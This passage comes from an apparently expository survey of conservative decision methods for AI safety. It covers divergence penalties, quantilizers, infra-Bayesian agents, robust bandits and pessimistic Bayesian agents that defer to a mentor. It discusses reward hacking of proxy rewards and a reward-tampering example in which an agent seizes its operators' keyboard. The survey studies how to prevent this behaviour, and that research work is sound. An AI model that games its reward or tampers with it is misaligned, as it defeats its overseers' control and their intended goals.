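As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. In the example above, the divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 between the two rows while KL falls. Zhang and colleagues proved that fixing the divergence of any order above 1 limits how far the proxy reward can rise, provided the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$. This condition covers many heavy tails but not the power law in the example. A ratio cap limits the rise for every nonnegative score with a finite average, since the new average is at most $1/q$ times the old one.

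They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a proxy reward, using a stronger reward model only for evaluation. Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the proxy scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves their ranking. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and leveled off. But the penalty coefficient was the same in every case, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so higher orders also made the penalty stronger. Some of the improvement may come from the penalty's strength rather than its type.

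Other work starts from a different assumption about the hidden error. If its standard deviation under $D$ is at most $\sigma$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S[c]-\mathbb{E}_D[c]\le\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(S\|D)},$$

so the matching penalty is a chi-squared divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes a known correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. The penalty comes with a provable improvement in true reward, and in tests it often did better than KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the correlation assumption and optimizes directly for the worst true reward that satisfies it. The choice among these penalties is therefore a choice of plausible set: a bound on the average hidden cost leads to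 a ratio cap, a bound on its spread to chi-squared, and a bound on its exponential average to KL.

Combining several kinds of caution can be wasteful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. It finds that adding a KL penalty excludes some good policies, although the same penalty greatly helps with an ordinary reward model.

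### The price of staying close

In *best-of-n*, a common practice similar to quantilizing, the developer draws $n$ responses from the reference model and uses the one with the highest reward. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely, so the worst-case hidden cost is the same as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10 at the same worst-case hidden cost. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and proposes a pessimistic sampling method whose performance doesn't degrade as $n$ grows.

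*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah and colleagues do not expect quantilizers to provide enough safety to justify the loss in performance, which they consider significant because a quantilizer restricts the agent's planning and execution uniformly. They also note that most methods of this kind have not been tested in frontier systems, so their assessment is a forecast.

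The guarantee is weaker for more ambitious tasks. Suppose the only good solution is a plan that people would produce once in a billion attempts. To choose it reliably, the agent needs a $q$ of about $10^{-9}$, so the hidden cost can be up to a billion times that of human behavior. If the best hundredth of human work is good enough, the limit is 100 times.

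## Partial descriptions of the world: infra-Bayesian agents

While a quantilizer deals with unknown harms by staying near behavior that people trust, an infra-Bayesian agent tries to learn about the world, although it will never have a complete model of it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in a series of online posts that began in 2020. Their theory applies worst-case choice over credal sets to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

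### When every hypothesis is false

In a realizable problem, where the true environment has positive prior probability, a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually match what happens, provided the learner keeps following the same policy. This guarantee doesn't hold in *unrealizable* learning, where the true environment isn't among the hypotheses.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses a coin-flipping example to show how badly a Bayesian learner can fail. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles near one half, which is wrong but tolerable.

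Now suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. If it always bets on the likelier side, it loses for roughly the first third of every run, however long the game lasts. Betting that each flip repeats the last one would win nearly every time, but the learner's prior contains no hypothesis in which the order of flips matters.

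Adding hypotheses fixes this example but not the general problem, because an agent can't compute with any hypothesis that describes the whole world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are all simple enough to compute, have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

Other learners cause the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. A strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may lie outside $H$. So if Alice's strategy is in $H$, Bob may need one that isn't, and then Alice's hypotheses don't include his strategy.

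The usual response is an *agnostic* guarantee, which requires no assumptions about the environment but ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside simple prediction tasks. In reinforcement learning, these guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data.

### Hypotheses with gaps

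An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes part of the world and leaves the rest unspecified. On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 0 corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give this property probability 1. The even-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate, and the agent doesn't need to assign a probability to any of them.

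The agent puts a prior over hypotheses of this kind. If hypothesis $i$ has credal set $\mathcal{C}_i$ and prior weight $w_i$, a plan $a$ scores

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}_i}\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)].$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. Bayesian DRO uses the same formula, but its sets are small balls around complete models, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set that can leave most of the world unspecified.

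A designer can build such a hypothesis by leaving out detail. Suppose a delivery robot treats the main road as a single state, although the risk of a crash depends on traffic it doesn't track. The designer can give that state a range of crash probabilities that covers both light and heavy traffic. The merged model is a robust MDP, with a credal set for each uncertain transition. Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes how merging states in this way can preserve a performance guarantee in the detailed MDP.

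Gelb also uses a bet to show the effect of the gaps. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each question has a 50 percent chance that its answer is yes. The player wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet.

Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer can't influence the truth, expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But if the two answers are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time. Omega can therefore ask him a question he gets wrong with probability 3/4, and he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. In the worst case, every way of betting loses money on average, so she declines. If Omega actually chose by tossing a coin, she would be giving up an average of 5 cents a round.

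### A weighted mixture or a plain union

The prior allows an infra-Bayesian agent to learn. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to bet one unit, at even odds, that an odd-numbered bit will be 0. It has a hypothesis *zeros*, with weight $w$, under which all these bits are 0, and a hypothesis *anything*, with weight $1-w$, which allows every sequence.

Consider the plan of betting until the first loss. Under *zeros* it wins 100. Under *anything* its worst result is $-1$, when the first bet loses. The plan scores

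$$100w-(1-w)=101w-1,$$

compared with 0 for never betting. The agent therefore tries the bet if $w$ is above 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Without the weights, the agent takes the worst case over the union of the two sets. The set *anything* contains every distribution in *zeros*, so the union is *anything*. The plan's worst case is therefore $-1$, and the agent never bets, however many zeros it has seen.

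The weighted version is also equivalent to maximin over a single plausible set. That set contains every distribution that can be formed by choosing one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them using the prior weights. In the example, these are all the distributions under which the 100 bits are all 0 with probability at least $w$. The prior weights thus help determine which scenarios count as plausible.

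The agent still needs a prior over partial descriptions, and a designer who couldn't defend one over complete worlds may object to that. In this example the exact weight hardly matters, since the agent tries the bet for any $w$ above 1 percent. It matters more when exploring risks a larger loss. If the first loss is 1,000 units instead of one, the agent needs a weight of at least 10/11 on *zeros* to try the bet.

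A mixture and a union differ most when one hypothesis gives every option the same terrible score. For example, the delivery robot with a failure probability of 0.05 could also have a hypothesis in which a meteor strikes and every option scores −100.

| | Main road | Footpath | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Meteor | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Mixture, 5% on the meteor | −0.725 | −1.865 | −5 |
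| Union | −100 | −100 | −100 |

In the mixture, the meteor subtracts 5 from every option and slightly shrinks the differences between them, so the robot still takes the main road. In the union, the meteor is the worst case for every option, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them.

A small difference between the hopeless outcomes can make the union agent behave worse than it would with no difference. If being at the depot when the meteor strikes scores −99 instead of −100, the union agent stays there on every ordinary day to gain that one point. The mixture agent still takes the road, because its score for the depot rises only to −4.95.

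One reader of the original posts objected on similar grounds that, in the worst case, a person dies of a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses policies by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, so it doesn't consider the worst case of everything. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that the limit holds and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it can't learn.

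The reply works if the prior gives such a hypothesis enough weight, but it doesn't deal with every far-fetched threat, because a catastrophe cancels out only if it is equally bad for every action. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.001 to a hypothesis in which crossing the road leads to a loss of 10,000 and the other options are unaffected. That lowers the road's score by about 10 points, so the robot chooses the footpath. An ordinary Bayesian has the same problem with tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

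### Updating without changing the plan

A maximin agent can abandon a good plan halfway through, as it did at the hut between gates A and B. The gates are open with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, for some $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. At the start, planning to go through both gates had a better worst case than planning to stop at the hut, 0.16 against 0.06. But after passing gate A, the agent compared a worst case of 0.2 for going on with a sure 0.3 at the hut, and stopped.

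The agent goes wrong by updating each distribution separately and then treating them all alike. It is four times as likely to get through gate A at $p=0.8$ as at $p=0.2$, but it ignores this in its comparison at the hut. It also ignores what it would have received if gate A had been shut.

Infra-Bayesian agents keep both pieces of information. They replace each distribution $\mu$ with an *affine measure*, or *a-measure*, which is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$. The scale $\lambda$ records how much weight the distribution still has, and the offset $b$ records value from branches that the evidence has ruled out. For a payoff function $f$, an a-measure gives the value

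$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

The *lower expectation* of $f$ is the smallest of these values over all a-measures in the set, and the agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every a-measure has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$.

Let $L$ equal 1 in histories that fit a new observation and 0 in all others, and let $g$ be the total payoff of a history. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

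$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]\bigr).$$

The first part discards the histories that the observation ruled out but does not scale the weights of the remaining ones back up to a total of 1. The second part adds the value of the discarded histories to the offset.

For the gates, reaching the hut turns each $p$ into an a-measure with a total weight of $p$. Suppose the agent receives a consolation payment $c$ if gate A is shut. The offset is then $c(1-p)$, and the two options at the hut have the lower expectations

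$$\min_p\,[\,0.3p+c(1-p)\,]\quad\text{and}\quad\min_p\,[\,p(1-p)+c(1-p)\,].$$

These are the same worst cases that the two plans had at the start, so the agent has no reason to switch plans. The table compares this update with simpler ones.

| Choice at the hut | Separate updates | Scale only | Scale and offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$: stop | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| $c=0$: go on | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
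| $c=0.5$: stop | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| $c=0.5$: go on | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

With no consolation payment, the original plan was to go on. With a payment of 0.5, the plan was to stop, because a low $p$ is no longer disastrous and the agent mainly has to guard against a high one. Separate updates always make the agent stop, and scaling alone always makes it go on. Only the full update follows the original plan in both cases.

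A final step shifts and rescales the values so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. With $c=0.5$, this turns 0.34 and 0.26 into 0.48 and 0.32 and doesn't change the ranking.

A rectangular set also prevents the change of mind, but the infra-Bayesian update does so without adding scenarios to the designer's set. However, the agent's beliefs after an observation then depend on its payoffs and on what it would have done in the branch that didn't happen. If its goals changed, it would have to recalculate its offsets from the start, whereas a Bayesian could keep the same posterior and make a new plan.

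When an observation rules out a hypothesis in a mixture, the update stops that hypothesis from influencing the agent. For example, if an odd-numbered bit turns out to be 1, every distribution in *zeros* gets a scale of 0, so the hypothesis adds the same constant to every remaining option. If the agent has only one a-measure, the update is Bayes' rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update in 1993, and Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism in applying imprecise probability to reinforcement learning.

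### Agents that something else can predict

The same machinery lets infra-Bayesian agents deal with environments that predict them. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Aryal and colleagues use payoffs of 1 for the transparent box and 10 for a full opaque one.

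If the plausible set allows any prediction, taking the opaque box alone has a worst case of 0 and taking both has a worst case of 1. The agent therefore takes both, and gets 1 if the predictor is accurate. Kosoy and Appel change the set by adding a rule that the agent receives an infinite payoff whenever the prediction is false. The adversary then never chooses a false prediction. Taking the opaque box alone now has a worst case of 10, while taking both still has a worst case of 1, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

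The infinite payoff is harmless because the agent never observes a false prediction. On AXRP, Kosoy gave a neater version in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the hypothesis rules out that event. Removing the scenarios in which the predictor is wrong reverses the decision, even though the payoffs in the boxes haven't changed.

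The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the small one. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so nothing proves the prediction false, and the adversary can still choose that prediction.

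Aryal and colleagues tested a program on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box is worth $10\alpha$ on average and taking both is worth $11-10\alpha$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the program took both boxes below that threshold and only the opaque one above it. It also found the best policy in several related problems, some of which require randomizing.

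This tested only planning, not learning, because the program was given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It succeeded because it calculated each policy's value with the prediction depending on that policy. Worst-case reasoning did not contribute to its success. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends leaving the transparent box.

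### Robust bandits and their benchmark

A theorist needs a benchmark to judge whether an agent learns well. The simplest setting for one is a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or *arms*, and observes an outcome each time. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gave each arm an unknown credal set of outcome distributions. These problems are now called *robust bandits*.

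The agent knows a class $H$ of hypotheses, and each hypothesis $h$ gives every arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$. The true hypothesis $h^*$ is fixed throughout. In each round the agent picks an arm $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and the agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it and receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. The best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees per round is

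$$V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

Regret over $T$ rounds is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$R_T=TV^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

The benchmark is therefore an agent that knows $h^*$ but not the adversary's choices. Ordinary bandit theory uses a higher benchmark, such as the best arm in the true environment or the best single arm in hindsight.

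A loose hypothesis makes the robust benchmark very easy to meet. If $h^*$ allows any average reward between 0 and 1 on every arm, $V^*$ is 0 and even the worst agent has no regret. Including a loose hypothesis in the class does no harm by itself, because an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once, and a regret bound that covers the whole class then applies to the one with the highest guaranteed reward. But if no tighter hypothesis in the class is true, the bound guarantees little.

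In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Each probability can change arbitrarily within its range at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

The agent has no regret relative to $V^*=0.4$. Relative to the best arm in the true environment, it can lose up to 0.3 per round, when arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed region, and one that is certain arm 1 is better can lose 0.5 per round. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test comes from the choice of Bayesian agents it was compared with.

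The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if arm 1 keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because some mechanism might make arm 1 look attractive and then pay less once the agent chooses it. Never switching is the exact maximin policy for this set, but a designer can get most of the protection without giving up learning. Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to *adversarial bandits*, which can be handled by a standard algorithm called Exp3. Exp3 chooses at random and gradually favors arms that have paid well. By a textbook bound, its expected shortfall from the best single arm in hindsight is at most $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of arms.

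With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 236. Exp3 therefore earns at least 3,764 on average whatever the adversary does, compared with 4,000 for always pulling arm 2. If arm 1 gives a constant reward of 0.7 and arm 2 gives 0.4, Exp3 earns at least 6,764 on average, while the agent that never switches still gets 4,000. That agent gives up a possible gain of more than 2,700 to avoid risking about 6 percent of its guaranteed 4,000. An infra-Bayesian agent would also have a reason to try arm 1 if we added a hypothesis under which the probabilities stay fixed.

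### Pessimistic within a hypothesis, optimistic across them

Exp3's regret bound grows with the number of arms, so the algorithm isn't useful when there are very many. Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm for a large class of robust bandits that achieves regret of about $\sqrt T$ against $TV^*$, but with no guarantee that it runs quickly. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a fast algorithm for a special case.

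In their problem, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the arm $x$ to the average outcome $y$:

$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

The adversary can choose any average outcome in the ball that satisfies the equations. For example, a hypothesis might specify a robot's average delivery time for each speed but not its fuel use.

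The learner doesn't know the equations. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing the combinations of arms and average outcomes it currently considers possible. For each arm, it finds the worst reward among the possible outcomes, then plays the arm whose worst reward is highest. This rule is pessimistic, but the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because the ellipsoid starts small and a minimum over few outcomes tends to be high. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm to learn more.

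The learner plays its chosen arm many times and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, the arm's average reward was about as high as the learner calculated, which is at least roughly $V^*$. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log T$ enlargements can happen.

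With blocks of $n$ rounds, a surprising block costs at most about $n$ in regret and an ordinary one about $\sqrt n$, because of random noise in the average. There are about $T/n$ ordinary blocks. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is smallest in order of magnitude at $n=T^{2/3}$. The regret is then also about $T^{2/3}$.

The better version ends a block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough. It also scores each arm by considering every outcome in the ball, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times a measure of how far the outcome lies outside what the learner has seen. The regret is then about $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$, which is about $\sqrt T$ when $\lambda=\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret falls from $T^{2/3}=10{,}000$ to $\sqrt T=1{,}000$. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt T$, because that is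 already the limit for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found it using their accumulated notes.

The learner doesn't have to discover all of $h^*$, because it loses nothing by ignoring freedom that the adversary never uses. But the set of outcomes it plans for grows only when something unexpected happens. Under the likelihood rule of Löhr and colleagues, by contrast, the plausible set starts wide and shrinks as data accumulate. Learning from surprises is fine when the harm from each one is tolerable. The regret bound grows with the range of possible rewards, so it is a weak guarantee for a robot whose first surprise could be falling into a river.

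Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations become slightly more complicated. The simplex case is inconvenient because probabilities over a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

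*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. It measures a problem's difficulty by how much regret an agent could suffer under hypotheses that the agent can hardly rule out given its current estimate. The paper bounds how much experience the agent needs, but not how long the computation would take.

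### Trap bandits

Aryal and colleagues also built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning program, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The update never creates new corner points in the set of a-measures, so the program stores only the corners. To test the program, they gave it a single a-measure and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits. The two agents behaved identically when run with matched random seeds.

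The main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets are for 100 rounds, with a 1 percent chance of the −1,000 reward on each pull of the trapped arm.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. The greedy ones always take the arm with the highest expected reward. The others use *Thompson sampling*, in which they draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true. In the table, regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn if the true world were known.

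| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
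| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so in the median risky run the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once, while it was still learning which arm was which. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling it until a catastrophe occurred. An agent that does this has a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe within 100 pulls, close to the observed 65 percent.

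The Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian, and its prior didn't need to be very accurate. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, it gains 0.4 per pull from that arm in a safe world, but in a risky world the trap reduces its reward by 10 on average. A Bayesian therefore avoids the arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4 percent. A prior of 50 percent would have made it as cautious as taking the worst case over the union. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning does better than a prior that treats a common danger as very unlikely.

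In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward in nearly every round. The better arm yields 0.4 more per pull than the cautious arm, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled the cautious arm 99 times out of 100. Even counting the catastrophes, always pulling the better arm would earn an average of $0.7-0.01\times10=0.6$ per round, twice as much as the cautious arm. Aryal and colleagues attribute this loss to keeping the risky world in the set without a weight.

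They also say that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. More rounds would not help it in the safe worlds, because the arm it settles on never gives evidence about the trap.

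## Models that remain probable: pessimistic Bayesian agents

The agent in the trap-bandit experiment kept the risky world in its plausible set no matter how rare risky worlds were. A pessimistic Bayesian agent keeps a scenario only while it remains probable enough given the evidence. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent to avoid kinds of failure that nobody had described to it.

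### The top share of the posterior

The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models. Each one takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives probabilities for what comes next. The agent gives every model a positive prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by posterior probability and adds them to its plausible set, starting from the top, until their total probability exceeds a number $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy that solves

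$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale the total so that it does too.

Suppose the delivery robot's posterior gives probability 0.90 to a failure rate of 0.05, 0.07 to a rate of 0.10, 0.02 to a rate of 0.30 and 0.01 to a rate of 0.50. With $\beta=0.85$ the first model is enough, and the robot takes the main road. With $\beta=0.95$ it needs the first two, so it plans for a failure rate of 0.10 and takes the footpath. With $\beta=0.98$ it needs the first three, so it plans for a rate of 0.30 and stays at the depot. A model has no influence on the decision until $\beta$ is high enough to include it in the set, and then it can determine the decision by itself.

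As data accumulate, the predictions of the models in the set come to match the true consequences of the actions the agent takes. Their predictions can still differ for actions it never takes, and the safety result relies on these differences.

### The doomed twin

Let $E$ be some event that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a river, and let $\mu$ be the true world-model. Let $\mu_E$ be a second model that makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever.

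Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish $\mu$ from this twin model. The ratio of the twin's posterior probability to that of $\mu$ therefore stays at its starting value, $c$. If the true model $\mu$ has posterior probability $w_t$ at time $t$, the twin has $c\,w_t$.

The twin must be in the plausible set whenever $c\,w_t>1-\beta$, because the other models' weights then sum to less than $\beta$. Any policy that starts by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent takes another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise asks for help.

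It remains to show that $w_t$ is unlikely to fall too far. Evidence can mislead the agent for a while, but it can't do so reliably. On average, the quantity $1/w_t$ doesn't rise over time when the data come from the true model. By a standard inequality for such processes, the chance that it ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. So if $w$ is the prior probability of the truth, $w_t$ ever falls to $(1-\beta)/c$ with a probability of at most $(1-\beta)/(cw)$. This gives the theorem. With probability at least

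$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action it chose itself.

With $w=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, the twin's prior probability is 0.001, and the bound works out as follows.

| $\beta$ | Guaranteed chance of never causing $E$ first |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | none |
| 0.999 | none |
| 0.9999 | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99% |

For 99 percent assurance, the designer must set $1-\beta$, the share of the posterior left out, to at most 0.00001. The same $\beta$ covers every event whose twin has a relative weight of at least 0.1, because the guarantee for each of them can fail only through the same drop in $w_t$. There can be at most 990 such events, since each twin takes up at least 0.001 of the prior. Twins for events that take longer to describe would normally get less weight. If the relative weight $c$ is one in a million, $1-\beta$ can be at most $10^{-10}$.

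Cohen and Hutter point out that a designer can improve $w$ by letting a trusted mentor act first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raises $w$ to 0.5, $1-\beta$ can be 0.0005. The mentor's period doesn't improve $c$, however, because the twin predicted everything in it as well as the truth did.

The proof does not depend on $E$ being bad, so the designer never has to define "bad". For the same reason, the agent is as cautious about a first success as it is about a first disaster.

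Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea to reward tampering, though only informally. Suppose the agent can either do its job or seize the keyboard its operators use to enter its reward. On one model, reward is whatever someone types, so seizing the keyboard is worth 1. On another, reward is how satisfied the operators are, so seizing it is worth 0.05. Doing the job is worth 0.6 on both. An expected-value agent that gives the first model a probability of 0.7 values seizure at 0.715, so it seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values seizure at 0.05, so it does its job.

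### Asking a mentor

With $\beta$ at 0.99999, the agent will often find, for every available action, a plausible model in which that action leads to zero reward. A pure maximin agent would then score every action at zero and have no reason to prefer any of them. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead lets its mentor decide. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The mentor's actions can also rule out a model that keeps the agent from trying something new. Suppose a robot has never used a certain bridge, and its set of models includes one in which the first crossing ends all reward. The mentor crosses the bridge and receives a reward of 0.3. The model predicted zero, so its probability falls to zero and it no longer keeps the robot off the bridge. For this to work, Cohen and Hutter assume that the true reward never falls below some small positive number. The agent can then face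 a worst case of zero, whatever it does, only a finite number of times.

The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value $X$ of following that mentor in that world. It defers when $X>Y+Z$, where $Y$ is the best worst-case value the agent can get by itself and $Z$ is a random positive number. With $Y$ at 0.3 and $Z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 30 percent of the time when $X$ is 0.9 and 10 percent when $X$ is 0.5. The mentor explores on the agent's behalf here, whereas robust MDPs and plain maximin bandits give an agent no reason to explore.

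Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor tends to zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They give no rate for either result, so a designer can't tell from the theorems how long the agent will rely on the mentor.

In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any $\beta$. An observer who tests whether the choices are fair will eventually become 99 percent sure that they aren't, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice.

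The theorem excludes events that happen on the mentor's turn, so the agent has not broken a precedent here. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the agent's own choices bring the evidence near the threshold, and the mentor then probably takes the last step. This is harmless with coins, but with a real hazard the mentor has to be safe in situations the agent has led it into, including ones the mentor would never have entered on its own. Cohen and Hutter raise a similar worry about schemes in which a human steps in to stop an agent, because people may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster even if they would never stumble into it themselves.

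### Conditions for the guarantee

The agent's models must include the true world, which infra-Bayesian agents try not to assume. The models must also include the doomed twins. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers events that a program can detect within similar limits, but a catastrophe that is too hard to detect has no twin among the models.

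The agent also needs unlimited computing power. Cohen and Hutter give a program that approximates it by examining every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are $8^{44}$ futures, or about $5\times10^{39}$.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that an agent with $\beta=0.99$ would be useful because it would exploit any pattern it was more than 99 percent sure of, and people miss many such patterns. This is plausible, but at $\beta=0.99$ the theorem can never give 99 percent assurance of safety. That would require $cw$, the prior probability of the twin, to be 1, which would leave no prior probability for the true model. The arguments for usefulness and safety therefore apply to different agents.

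### Bounding the probability of harm

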